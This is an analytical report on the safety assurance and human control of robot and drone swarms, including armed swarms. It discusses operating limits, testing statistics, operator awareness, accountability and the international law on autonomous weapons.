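Making each decision more accurate helps, but to keep the chance of any wrongful strike on a mission below 1 per cent, the software can be wrong only about once in 10,000 decisions, even if its errors are independent.

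### Limits instead of forecasts

An engineer can avoid some of these forecasts by setting operating limits. These restrict the swarm's area, time, type of target or number of strikes, whatever its drones do. William Roper's box over China Lake was a limit on area. If no drone can leave the box and no wreckage can land outside it, the people outside are safe however the drones fly. The engineer has to show that the limit will hold, but she doesn't have to predict any drone's path.

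A safety argument needs evidence that each drone can turn round before it crosses the boundary. Suppose a search drone flies straight towards the boundary at 15 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 5 metres, its software takes one second to react, and it banks at 30 degrees, so its turning circle has a radius of 40 metres. In still air, the drone needs about 60 metres to turn back. With a wind of 10 metres per second behind it, it needs about 120 metres, because the wind carries it outwards until it has turned most of the way round. The software must therefore start the turn at least 120 metres inside the boundary, and further inside if a drone that loses power could glide across it.

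She also needs evidence that the boundary will keep working if the software that divides up the search crashes or issues an absurd order, which is easier to show if the boundary software runs on separate hardware. She needs the same evidence for jamming and false navigation signals. And since all forty drones probably carry the same map, one wrong coordinate could send all of them over the same village. Testing forty copies of the boundary software wouldn't reveal this error if each copy enforced the wrong map correctly.

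A limit on the whole group is harder to enforce than a limit on each drone. Suppose the forty drones are allowed twelve strikes in total and keep count by radio. If the network splits into two halves before the first strike, each half could make twelve strikes, for a total of twenty-four. If the commander instead arms only twelve drones, with one warhead each, the limit holds without the drones having to communicate.

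A limit of twelve strikes still allows twelve wrongful ones, but limits can reduce the harm when the error rate is unusually high. Suppose a commander authorises the 100 strikes ten at a time and has someone check the results before each new batch. If fog raises the error rate to 30 per cent, the swarm would make about 30 wrongful strikes without these checks. The first ten strikes would include at least one error about 97 times in 100, and if the commander stopped there, the swarm would have made 3 wrongful strikes on average. This only works if the person checking can recognise a wrongful strike before the next batch is authorised.

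### Limits that move with the drones

Drones can also use limits to avoid collisions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights with up to eight drones. Twice a second, each drone calculates a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and the errors in its measurements, and broadcasts the box to the others. If a box it receives overlaps its own, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear. No drone has to predict where its neighbours will go.

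The boxes only help if they arrive, and on average each drone received 60 per cent of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues reasoned that if a drone sends five messages before a collision, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. This assumes the losses are independent. Suppose instead that each lost message is followed by another with probability 0.7, as could happen when another drone blocks the signal for a few seconds. With the same overall loss of 40 per cent, all five messages then fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7⁴, and the chance that at least one arrives drops to 90 per cent. Evidence for this limit therefore has to include how the losses cluster.

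A mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for such evidence. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026), each simulated drone moves only within a cell of space that no neighbour may enter. The paper proves that the drones can't collide as long as every drone has such a cell, but in a dense jam some may not have one. Drones overlapped in only 5 of 21,088 simulated runs. Even so, anyone who relies on the proof for a claim about single drones still has to predict how often the real swarm as a whole will get into a jam.

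Stopping also isn't always safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which puts an independent safety system in charge of a robot with unverified control software, notes that stopping can be unsafe if the robot is in a hazardous place. A drone that hovers to avoid a collision uses up its battery, and if thirty others hover around it, the swarm has replaced a collision hazard with congestion.

Giacomossi and colleagues treat the swarm's coordination software as untrustworthy and propose a separate monitor on each drone. If a motor doesn't turn at the commanded speed, the monitor limits the drone's speed. If satellite navigation becomes too imprecise, it makes the drone land, and if contact with the swarm is lost for too long, it sends the drone back to base. It also alerts the other drones so they can take over the work. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) uses analogue circuits in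 a similar role, where they can block an unsafe command.

Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that the monitor must catch more than 99.91 per cent of flight-critical faults to meet the target of one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours. Nobody could demonstrate that target by flying, because it would take 30 million hours without a crash, or about 3,400 years of continuous flight by one drone. But engineers could test the monitor in a laboratory by deliberately causing faults. If it caught about 3,300 in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99.91 per cent of faults of that kind. They would still have to show that the faults they caused resemble those that occur in flight, and that two faults seldom happen together.

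### A checklist for finding the hazards

An engineer can't limit a hazard that she hasn't thought of. In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) give ten questions to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. They apply the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots, "bubblebots", which spread out over a harbour and light up in colours that show how polluted the water is.

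The first four questions concern the project as a whole. Is this an ethical use of a swarm? Is it legal? Can anyone analyse its failures? Can users stop unwanted behaviour? To help analyse failures, Hunt and Hauert suggest recording each robot's sensor readings and messages, as a flight recorder does, or filming the whole swarm from outside. To stop unwanted behaviour, an operator on the quay broadcasts a stop message, which the robots pass on to one another before gathering for collection.

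The other six questions ask about three kinds of danger, each once for a single robot and once for the swarm:

| Danger | From one bubblebot | From the swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm (questions 5 and 6) | A seabird eats it, or it sinks and becomes litter | The robots pile up in one place and damage a boat, or disturb the feeding of animals |
| Behavioural harm (7 and 8) | A noisy sensor makes its light flicker and alarms people on the quay | The swarm misses real pollution, or a false alarm disrupts the harbour |
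| Security (9 and 10) | Someone reprograms it | Someone adds robots with false readings, or plants a fake pollutant |

The evidence is divided in the same way. To answer question 5, engineers can put a few robots in the water and see whether birds try to eat them. That test can't answer question 6, which requires a study of wildlife around the whole swarm and a program that keeps the robots from crowding together. For question 8, Hunt and Hauert want the group's behaviour either proved correct or tested thoroughly in simulation and reality, perhaps with an approval process like the one for medicines. Until then, they suggest letting the swarm report only pollutants that aren't critical to safety and that a person can easily check.

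The checklist gives no thresholds and doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so an engineer with weak evidence could still answer every question. Hunt and Hauert call it preliminary. It is probably most useful early in a project, when someone who has worked hard on making each robot safe might otherwise forget to ask whether a hundred of them are safe together.

### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

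A more detailed method comes from Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, whose title stands for the assurance of emergent behaviour in autonomous robotic swarms. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning because the existing standards for industrial and service robots deal with individual robots and don't cover safety at the level of the swarm. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. The method has six stages:

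1. Scope. The developers describe the cloakroom, the robots' sensors and radios, and the job, and they list hazards such as a blocked path. The description is partly about single robots, but the safety requirements that result apply to the whole swarm.
2. Safety requirements. The developers turn the hazards into numbers. At the level of the group, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. At the level of the single robot, none may exceed 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulator.
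3. Data. The developers decide which tests would be representative, for example on sloping floors and with broken radios. They also fix what each robot can know, such as messages only from robots within 5 metres. The tests provide evidence about the group, while the restrictions apply to each robot.
4. Design. The developers write rules for the single robot and test whether the group then does its job.
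5. Verification. The developers check the group against each requirement with a suitable method. A simulation or a physical trial suits the effect of a faulty wheel, while a mathematical model can give the probability that too many robots stand still.
6. Deployment. The developers list the ways in which the real cloakroom may differ from the tests, then try the swarm in realistic conditions with a means of shutting all of it down.

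At every stage, the developers also fill in a template for part of the safety argument, and the completed templates make up the safety case. A diagram in *AERoS* shows how a failure in one robot spreads through its neighbours to become a hazard of the swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues admit that the real sequence can be hard to separate into distinct causes. They also haven't worked through the whole process for any swarm.

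Some of the requirements would be very hard to check, and a precise limit is of little use if no feasible test can show whether the swarm meets it. One requirement allows fewer than one high-impact collision per day when there are no faults. Another requires such collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the healthy swarm had one collision every ten days, that limit would be one extra collision in about 27 years. Even in a simulator, the developers would need around eight million collisions with all radios working, and as many with a tenth of them broken, to detect a difference that small.

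The team later tested one requirement, that no robot ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) had five robots fetch three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. They ran a simple simulator 1,000 times, a detailed one 10 times, and the real robots 5 times, for 200 seconds each. Robots entered the zone in both simulators and in reality. This agreement gives the developers good reason to spend money on changing the design.

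The amounts of time agreed less well. On average, a robot was in the zone for 46 of the 200 seconds in the detailed simulator and 73 in the physical trials. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulator and 44 in the trials. Chance may explain some of the difference, because the robots wander at random and the comparison is between ten runs and five. But a safety case that relied on the simulator's figures would have understated the danger.

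The robots broke the rule because nothing in their programs kept them out of the zone. The tape on the floor marked it only for the researchers. Any assurance that the robots would meet the requirement therefore depended on a forecast that five robots moving at random would miss the fire exit. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it. This rule would replace the forecast, but the developers would have to collect evidence that robots detect the beacon even in a crowd.

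### How much can test flights show?

Let q be the chance that a swarm fails on a sortie, and suppose that sorties are independent. The chance of n sorties without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The highest failure rate that an unbroken record leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Sorties without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
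| --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A swarm that fails on an average of one sortie in eleven would still complete thirty sorties without a failure about 6 times in 100. After 300 sorties without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 1 per cent; with one failure in 300, it is about 1.6 per cent. If the engineers then change the software to correct the fault, they may have to start the count again.

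Counting each drone's flight as a separate test is reasonable only for faults that strike drones separately, such as a worn motor. Thirty sorties with forty drones make 1,200 drone flights, and 1,200 flights without a failure would put an upper limit of 0.25 per cent on the failure rate. For shared faults, that limit can be badly wrong. Suppose a software error brings down the entire swarm on one sortie in 50. The chance that it never appears in 30 sorties is 0.98^30, or 55 per cent. If it doesn't appear, an engineer who counts drones would be confident that drones fail less than once in 400 flights, when the true rate is once in 50.

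Weaker correlations between drone failures also matter. If failures on the same sortie have a correlation of 0.1, then under the beta-binomial model the failure rate could be as high as about 0.64 per cent given the 1,200 flights, two and a half times the engineer's figure. The sorties may not be independent either. If she flies all thirty in one calm week, she has tested the swarm in only one set of weather conditions.

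The failure rate that the trials by Phillips and colleagues can rule out depends on whether we count flights or sorties. The drones made 140 individual flights, including those from six sorties with all eight drones. An operator deliberately ordered the drones to the same point in the sky, and they detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. If these are 140 independent trials, a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent remains possible. But drones on the same sortie share the same radio conditions and often the same near miss. A claim about eight drones flying together therefore has only six trials behind it, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. The method may well be much better than that, since the drones detected many separate threats in each sortie, but six sorties alone are not enough to show it.

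The strike example has the same problem in a more dangerous form. To show that software is wrong less than once in 10,000 decisions, engineers would need about 30,000 independent decisions in a row, all correct. A few hundred trials with 100 decisions each would reach that number, but if all of them took place in clear weather against familiar targets, they would provide almost no information about how the software performs in fog or against a new decoy.

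### Swarm assurance in 2025 and 2026

Most swarm research contains no field tests. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers from recent robotics and control conferences and found that 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment and 1 per cent used more than three drones outdoors. Kegeleirs and Birattari add that researchers often assume, without verifying, that a swarm tolerates faults and works at any size. Some formal proof methods require a lot of expertise, and many researchers settle for a demonstration, such as removing a few robots and showing that the rest carry on.

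Phillips and colleagues found several problems outdoors that such demonstrations can easily miss. Their original program was too slow to calculate the boxes in time, and coordination through one central computer failed because the small radios were too unreliable. Their simulator had delivered every message without loss or delay. In the first outdoor trials, message delays varied much more on two of the eight drones than on the others, although all eight had identical hardware and software, and the team didn't establish why. In the second round, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds, most of a four-second warning. The team calculated that the drones' computers could handle a swarm of 3,968, but they expect the radio network to fail at a much smaller size.

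But the proposals with the most complete arguments have the least flight experience. Giacomossi and colleagues trace each hazard to a required monitor and a reliability target, but they haven't built the monitor or flown the swarm. *Safe-ROS* verified one requirement, that a nuclear inspection robot stops when it gets too close to an obstacle, and acknowledges that a full safety argument would need much more. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several autonomous-machine projects and finds a similar difference between fields. A project on grasping space debris has formal proofs, run-time monitors and results from deliberately caused faults. The defence project, CoHoMa, has only preliminary evidence from test scenarios, and guaranteeing its most important behaviours in deployment is still an open problem.

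Sabine Hauert, who co-wrote the 2020 checklist, writes in the abstract of a May 2026 keynote talk that swarm robotics is close to offering ready-made solutions for real environments (*Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*; Hauert, 2026). But she adds that researchers still have to develop, among other things, systematic ways to design, monitor and validate emergent behaviour.

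## What must a human operator foresee and understand?

Limits can keep a swarm inside its area, but an operator still has to give it a task and notice when something goes wrong. She can't do this drone by drone. If she needs ten seconds to see where each of the forty search drones is and where it is heading, checking all of them takes 400 seconds, and by then the first drone she checked has flown about six kilometres.

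Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each unit in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive, and conclude that humans must instead control the swarm as a whole. An operator who took over drone 17, perhaps just after it had won the auction for an abandoned strip, would interfere with how the drones divide the work among themselves. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, cite simulations of foraging, in which robots look for scattered objects. Even simple autonomous swarms did better than people who controlled the robots' low-level actions, though people adapted better to messy surroundings.

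*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) classifies control tasks by how the operator's effort grows with n, the number of robots. If she directs independent robots one at a time, her effort is O(n), so twice as many robots take twice as much work. If she also has to coordinate them herself, as when several robots push one box, her effort grows faster than n. If the robots coordinate themselves and she commands only the group, her effort can be O(1), the same for ten robots as for a thousand. She loses some of this advantage if she has to split the swarm and give each part different orders.

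An online experiment in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) gives the O(1) idea some support. People used between 1 and 500 simulated particles to push a hexagonal object through an S-shaped maze, with the same total force regardless of the number. They were fastest with about 130 particles, but their times changed only gradually between 50 and 500. Unlike a particle left behind in the maze, though, a stray armed drone might do damage.

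### Four ways to influence a swarm

Kolling and colleagues describe four ways to influence a swarm, and Verbruggen applies the same four to military swarms.

The operator can choose a preset behaviour, such as "search", "gather" or "return". The US Naval Postgraduate School has been developing "playbooks" of these behaviours, and Verbruggen expects choosing from a playbook to be the most common method on the battlefield. The operator has to foresee what each behaviour will look like in the conditions she faces. Verbruggen objects that a playbook reflects what its designers intended, which may not be what the operator wants when the situation changes.

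An operator can also change a parameter, such as the minimum distance between drones. In a model of animal groups by the biologist Iain Couzin and his colleagues, each animal moves away from neighbours inside one radius, lines up with those inside a second and approaches those inside a third. Different radii can produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or a group that travels in parallel. The parameters are simple numbers, but anyone who changes one has to foresee its effect on the whole group, so engineers mostly set them during development.

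A third method is to steer one or a few drones and let the others react. The operator needs a fast radio link and an up-to-date picture to do this well. In a small study of a search for a radiation source, swarms with one human-steered robot did significantly better than fully autonomous ones. Kolling and colleagues also describe a comparison of two ways for a leader to influence its neighbours. The neighbours either recognise the leader and follow its heading, or can't tell it apart and average its heading with everyone else's. With averaging, if one of a drone's five neighbours is a leader that turns 30 degrees, the drone at first turns by only 6 degrees. Operators had better control when the robots could recognise the leader, but averaging worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

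Finally, she can change the environment the drones respond to, usually a virtual one. For example, she can mark an area as already explored, or place a virtual beacon that makes any nearby drone start circling. The drones' rules stay the same, and the mark also affects drones that arrive later. Operators have used such marks to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. But in a foraging task where both methods offered the same seven behaviours, untrained people did better by selecting a behaviour directly than by placing beacons.

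Verbruggen points out that many of these methods work indirectly. The swarm is an abstraction, and only the individual drones physically exist. An operator who moves a leader or changes a radius therefore changes what individual drones do and relies on a forecast of how the group will behave as a result.

### How UNIDIR's study ranks control architectures

The control architecture, which turns a command into tasks for the drones, partly determines how good that forecast can be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare four architectures. Centralised control relies on one leader drone, and hierarchical control relies on several squad leaders. In ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts a command to the whole swarm, and the drones decide how to carry it out. In behavioural control, every drone carries a library of preset behaviours, and the operator picks one.

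They define "predictability of behaviour" as the degree to which the operator can predict how the swarm will interpret her instructions and carry out a task. "Influence over behaviour" is the degree to which she can still intervene and change what the swarm, or any of its members, is doing. They also compare the architectures on speed, resilience and technological sophistication:

| | Centralised or hierarchical | Ensemble-level | Behavioural |
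| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability of behaviour | Higher | Lower | Higher than ensemble-level, if a preset behaviour fits the situation |
| Influence during the mission | More | Less | Less |
| Speed in acting on a command | Slower | Faster | Faster |
| Resilience to losses and jamming | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Technological sophistication | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The main trade-off is between predictability and resilience. With a single leader, the operator gives detailed orders that reach the other drones in one step, so she has a good idea of what they will do. But if an enemy shoots down the leader, the mission may stop unless another drone can take over. An ensemble-level swarm can redistribute the work after a loss, but this flexibility also makes its actions harder to foresee. A commander may put speed and resilience first in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences,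 but care more about predictability when attacking soft targets.

An operator who can't predict a swarm well could still manage if she could correct it quickly. Ensemble-level control is the hardest case because predictability and influence are both low.

The ranking is based on expert judgement. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli did their research in late 2019, using published work, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists. Nobody built the same swarm with four architectures and counted how often operators predicted its behaviour correctly. The ranking also applies only when everything else is equal, and it doesn't show how large the differences are.

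The result could also differ for another kind of prediction. The definition covers how the swarm carries out its task, but a planner may care only about how much ground it searches. If a centralised swarm has a 10 per cent chance of losing its only leader and abandoning the search, she might find its coverage harder to predict than that of an ensemble-level swarm that reorganises after every loss.

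### When the best command is to wait

An operator also has to judge when to give a command. Suppose, using invented figures, that the drones are flying in a line, 20 metres apart, and their last order was to spread out to 100 metres. Every minute, they halve the difference between their actual and ordered spacing. The operator now wants them 60 metres apart. If she gives the new order at once, they need more than five minutes to get within a metre of that spacing. If she waits one minute, the old order brings them to exactly 60 metres, and she can then order them to stay there.

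But her timing has to be good. If she gives the order ten seconds after the best moment, the whole manoeuvre takes over three minutes. If she is a minute late, it takes more than six, which is worse than not waiting at all.

Researchers call this effect "neglect benevolence", because the swarm benefits when the operator leaves it alone for a while. According to Kolling and colleagues, the first evidence came from a target-search experiment in *Neglect benevolence in human control of swarms in the presence of latency* (Walker et al., 2012). Operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands. The frequent commands may not have caused the difference, since operators whose searches were already going badly might have given more of them. Delays between operator and swarm reduced performance, but a display that predicted the swarm's movement made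 up for some of the loss.

Nagavalli and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of neglect benevolence in input timing for human interaction with robotic swarms*, tested timing more directly. Participants watched a swarm move from a random start towards one formation and chose when to order it into another, aiming to reach the second formation as soon as possible. The best moment to give the order was not always the earliest. Participants learned to get close to the best moment, but it is hard to see from the robots' movements alone, so they needed help. A display that drew on the control algorithm seemed to provide it.

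An operator who is busy watching robots may also misjudge how long she has waited. In *From One to Many* (2024), people used a single button to try to keep small robots inside an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.6 metres. Between one and all fifteen of the robots moved, and each trial lasted one, three or five minutes. *Classifying Subjective Time Perception in a Multi-robot Control Scenario Using Eye-tracking Information* (2025) uses eye-tracking recordings of the participants to classify how quickly time seemed to pass for them. If software could do this reliably, it might warn an operator whose sense of time was distorted. Timing an order is a different task from keeping robots inside an arena, so we can't infer from this experiment how large an operator's timing errors would be.

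Software could also take over some of the forecasting. Verbruggen suggests simulating a command's effects before sending it. In the spacing example, a simulation would find the best moment easily, but only if it started from the drones' real spacing. If the last report from the swarm were a minute old, an operator relying on the simulation would wait for a moment that had already passed.

### Can people tell what a swarm is doing?

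Hussein and Abbass use Mica Endsley's three-level account of situational awareness, in which an operator perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. With the search drones, she might perceive that twenty have stopped reporting, understand that the radio network has split, and foresee that a recall order would reach only the other twenty. She can do all this without a forecast for drone 17, though she may need to know which half of the network it is in.

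People can learn to predict how a swarm will behave as a group. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people saw a simulated swarm scattered among obstacles and chose whether dispersing or gathering would cover more of the area. Over 50 trials, the average share of correct choices rose from 60 per cent to 80 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. They were still choosing the worse behaviour one time in five. Practice also helped in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), where people who played a swarm-steering game repeatedly finished it faster.

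An operator has to recognise what a swarm is doing now before she can predict how it will respond. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing human perception of emergent swarm behaviors*, tested how well people recognise gathering, flocking and dispersing against background noise. People were good at recognising all three, and gathering was the easiest. In a war, robots are likely to be able to send back little data, and the data are likely to contain large errors. Walker, Lewis and Sycara warn that either problem may keep a behaviour from being apparent.

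Seeing the drones clearly may not be enough to understand the swarm. Verbruggen reports that operators often judge a swarm by its physical appearance, which doesn't always indicate how well it is performing. The search drones could hold an even formation while fog on their cameras hides the truck. In a swarm that decides by consensus, the operator also can't readily see the exchanges that lead to a decision. Drones voting on a target may look the same when the vote starts as they do a second before it ends.

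In two experiments, operators report how it feels to work with a swarm. *Fluidic Body* (2026) compares two ways of controlling a swarm in virtual reality. Participants practise with each for about ten minutes, then attempt six tasks of up to two minutes each. After each task, they answer questions about workload, embodiment (roughly, whether the swarm feels like part of their body) and agency (whether they feel they are causing its movements). In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), 16 people each steered one robot while software controlled the rest of the team. They earned 50 pence for every successful round and rated the team's warmth, competence and joint effort.

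These ratings could help designers make swarms that people are willing to work with. But an operator can feel in control without knowing what the swarm will do next, and can trust it too much. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people in an emergency evacuation followed a robot's directions to the exit even when the route was roundabout.

Hussein and Abbass describe a general test of situational awareness that is also a better test of foresight. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, asks the operator questions and compares the answers with the truth. For a swarm, the experimenter could ask how much ground the swarm will have covered in two minutes, or how many drones would obey a recall order.

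### The case for showing only the group

If the operator commands and forecasts the swarm as a group, forty moving icons may give her more detail than she can use. A group-level display instead shows quantities such as the swarm's centre, average heading and spread.

The best evidence for such a display comes from a foraging experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe. Some operators saw the position of one robot at a time, some saw the swarm's centre and average heading, and some saw the position of every robot. There was no statistically detectable difference between the last two groups. Operators also coped well when errors made individual robots' positions unreliable, presumably because many such errors cancel out in an average.

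This result doesn't prove that the two displays are equally good, since a real difference may not show up in a small experiment. The swarm also moved together, so its centre showed roughly where most of the robots were. An operator would learn much less from the centre of the forty search drones, because they are supposed to be spread across the square.

A group-level display also needs less radio capacity, which matters when an enemy is jamming the link, and it helps the operator keep an overview. The strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whom Hälterlein discusses, called this overview "topsight" and argued that whoever is in charge of a military swarm must keep it.

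### The drone that an average hides

An operator who watches only the swarm's average position can miss a drone that is about to hurt someone. If drone 17 flies three kilometres further east than it should, it moves the centre of the forty drones only 75 metres east. Random scatter could easily shift the centre by 230 metres even if every drone stayed inside the five-kilometre square, so a 75-metre shift would give the operator no reason to suspect that a drone had left it.

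Displaying extremes as well as averages is part of the solution. The distance between the two closest drones is a property of the group, and so are the lowest battery level and the furthest distance any drone has strayed outside the boundary. The operator could watch these three numbers instead of forty icons, and look at a single drone only when one of the numbers reached a dangerous level.

This works only for dangers that someone has thought of and that the drones can measure. A drone whose battery gauge is stuck at "full" won't show up as having the lowest battery. False alarms are also a problem. If each of forty drones raises one an hour, the operator gets one every 90 seconds, and with 250 drones, one about every 14 seconds. Hussein and Abbass report that interruptions increase workload and errors, and that people can take a long time to recover their grasp of the main task. An operator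 may respond by ignoring the alarms.

Strikes are the hardest case, because the harm depends on what each drone is about to hit. If a swarm proposes 100 strikes and a person needs 20 seconds to examine each picture, checking them all takes about 33 minutes. The commander can slow the swarm down, assign more people or authorise fewer strikes. Otherwise, most of the strikes will go ahead before anyone has looked at the target, even if the display shows the swarm as a whole clearly.

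An operator steering a swarm mainly needs to know the group's state and how it is likely to respond to her next command. She doesn't need to know why each drone turns when it does. But if a single drone can do serious harm, either a person must be able to foresee what it will do in time to stop it, or an operating limit must prevent the harm without human intervention. The operator also needs to know why a drone is doing something when she is deciding whether to overrule it. For example, if drone 17 is crossing the square to replace another drone, calling it back leaves a gap in the search, but if its compass has failed, she should call it back at once.

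### Responsibility without control

Verbruggen thinks it essential that humans remain completely accountable, but she doubts that it is just to hold an operator accountable for a weapon she can't fully control. People usually think of responsibility in terms of one person in full control of one machine. Using many networked machines at once may weaken the operator's sense that the outcome is her doing, yet others will hold her accountable if something goes terribly wrong.

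Officers already answer for soldiers whose movements they don't direct, but a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for what he does. A drone can do neither, so more of the responsibility has to fall on other people, including those who wrote the playbook, set the limits and approved the launch.

It would be fairer to judge the operator by what she could have foreseen and prevented. Suppose a drone turns towards a farmhouse 300 metres away at 15 metres per second. It will arrive in 20 seconds. If her display takes 5 seconds to flag the turn, she needs 10 to work out what is happening, and her order takes 3 to reach the drone, she has 2 seconds to decide. It would be unreasonable to say that she was in control just because she had a stop button.

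Hälterlein studies how military planners, mainly in the United States, think about this loss of direct control. Some of them want to replace detailed orders with "mission command", in which a person sets the goal and the swarm works out how to achieve it. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 robots in this way, using tactics from a playbook. An expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli in 2019 that people were still a long way from interacting intuitively with swarms of nearly that size.

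Hälterlein says that planners who adopt this approach have to avoid both "governing too little" and "governing too much". An operator who governs too little fails to deal with behaviour that could ruin the mission or harm people, while one who governs too much takes away the swarm's ability to adapt, or even causes the behaviour she wanted to prevent. The experiments on neglect benevolence suggest that governing too much is a real danger, since operators who intervened frequently tended to do worse. But these results don't justify simply leaving an armed swarm alone, because a badly timed command in the experiments only reduced performance, whereas waiting for an armed swarm to settle could get someone killed.

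Hälterlein also describes a vision of "human-swarm teaming" in which information flows both ways and the commander becomes one node in a network. He doubts that "control" is still the right word here. He wants to keep legal and moral standards, but he thinks the dangers multiply if people look only at the human's capacity for control or only at the machine's autonomy. His evidence comes from doctrine, research programmes and other documents, so it shows more about what planners hope for than about how much control operators have in practice.

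Describing the commander as one node among many also understates her power before launch, when she can still choose a smaller area, load fewer warheads or keep the swarm on the ground.

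## What do rules and policies on human control ask people to predict?

Most rules on human control depend on what a commander can foresee before launch. She may have to predict the effects of the attack, how the weapon will behave, or the conditions that will make it strike, depending on the rule.

Suppose she wants to send forty drones, each with one small warhead, into a valley of 25 square kilometres to destroy twelve missile launchers (an invented example). Trials suggest that the drones will destroy between nine and twelve launchers within 25 minutes. She can't say which drone will hit which launcher, or when.

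### The law that already applies

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, still applies to them. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to cancel an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined the protocol, so it doesn't bind them, but customary law binds them to many of the same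 rules.

None of this requires a forecast of each drone's path. When experts from the CCW states met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Singapore's delegate argued that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". On this view, lawyers assess a weapon by the effects of its normal or expected use. The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

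The number of launchers destroyed helps the commander estimate the military advantage, but she has to weigh that against the harm to civilians. If twelve drones destroy the twelve launchers, she also needs to know what could happen to the other 28 warheads.

She may also wonder how much counts as one attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that "military advantage" means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from parts of it. On that reading, she could count all forty drones together when estimating the advantage. She would still have to verify each target separately, because hitting eleven launchers correctly doesn't make up for hitting an ambulance with the twelfth strike.

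### The ICRC's 2021 position

The ICRC would go further and prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues quote this non-binding 2021 recommendation in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC's main reason is that unpredictable autonomous weapons have indiscriminate effects.

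The ICRC proposes to ban only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It can't mean that a user must foresee every strike, because by its own description no autonomous weapon would meet that requirement. The user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) cites this description and was published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons.

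According to the United Nations transcript of the 2026 talks, the ICRC's delegate said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Users must therefore be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" those effects. The launcher swarm's effects are fairly easy to anticipate, since nine to twelve is a narrow range, and they are limited by its boundary and its forty warheads. Directing them is harder, because the commander has to be confident that the drones will strike launchers and not objects that look like launchers.

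The delegate also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only because of its location, its intended use or how soldiers are using it. A commander who lets a swarm attack farmhouses that soldiers are using has to predict whether the soldiers will still be in each one when a drone arrives. She can largely avoid that difficult prediction if the targets are launchers, though the drones still have to recognise them.

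### Is "the system" the drone or the swarm?

CCW states have negotiated over a draft, called the rolling text, from the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using such a system if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also calls on states to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes.

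Under the draft, a system can consist of "one or more weapons" joined with other technology into a working whole, if it can find, choose and attack a target by itself. Forty drones that divide the launchers among themselves by radio fit this description, and drone 17 also fits it on its own, with its warhead, camera and software.

The choice changes what several of the rules require:

- If the system is the swarm, "nine to twelve launchers" is a forecast of its effects. If it is drone 17, the commander can say only that it has roughly one chance in four of destroying a launcher.
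- A limit of one strike per system allows forty strikes if each drone is a system, but only one if the swarm is.
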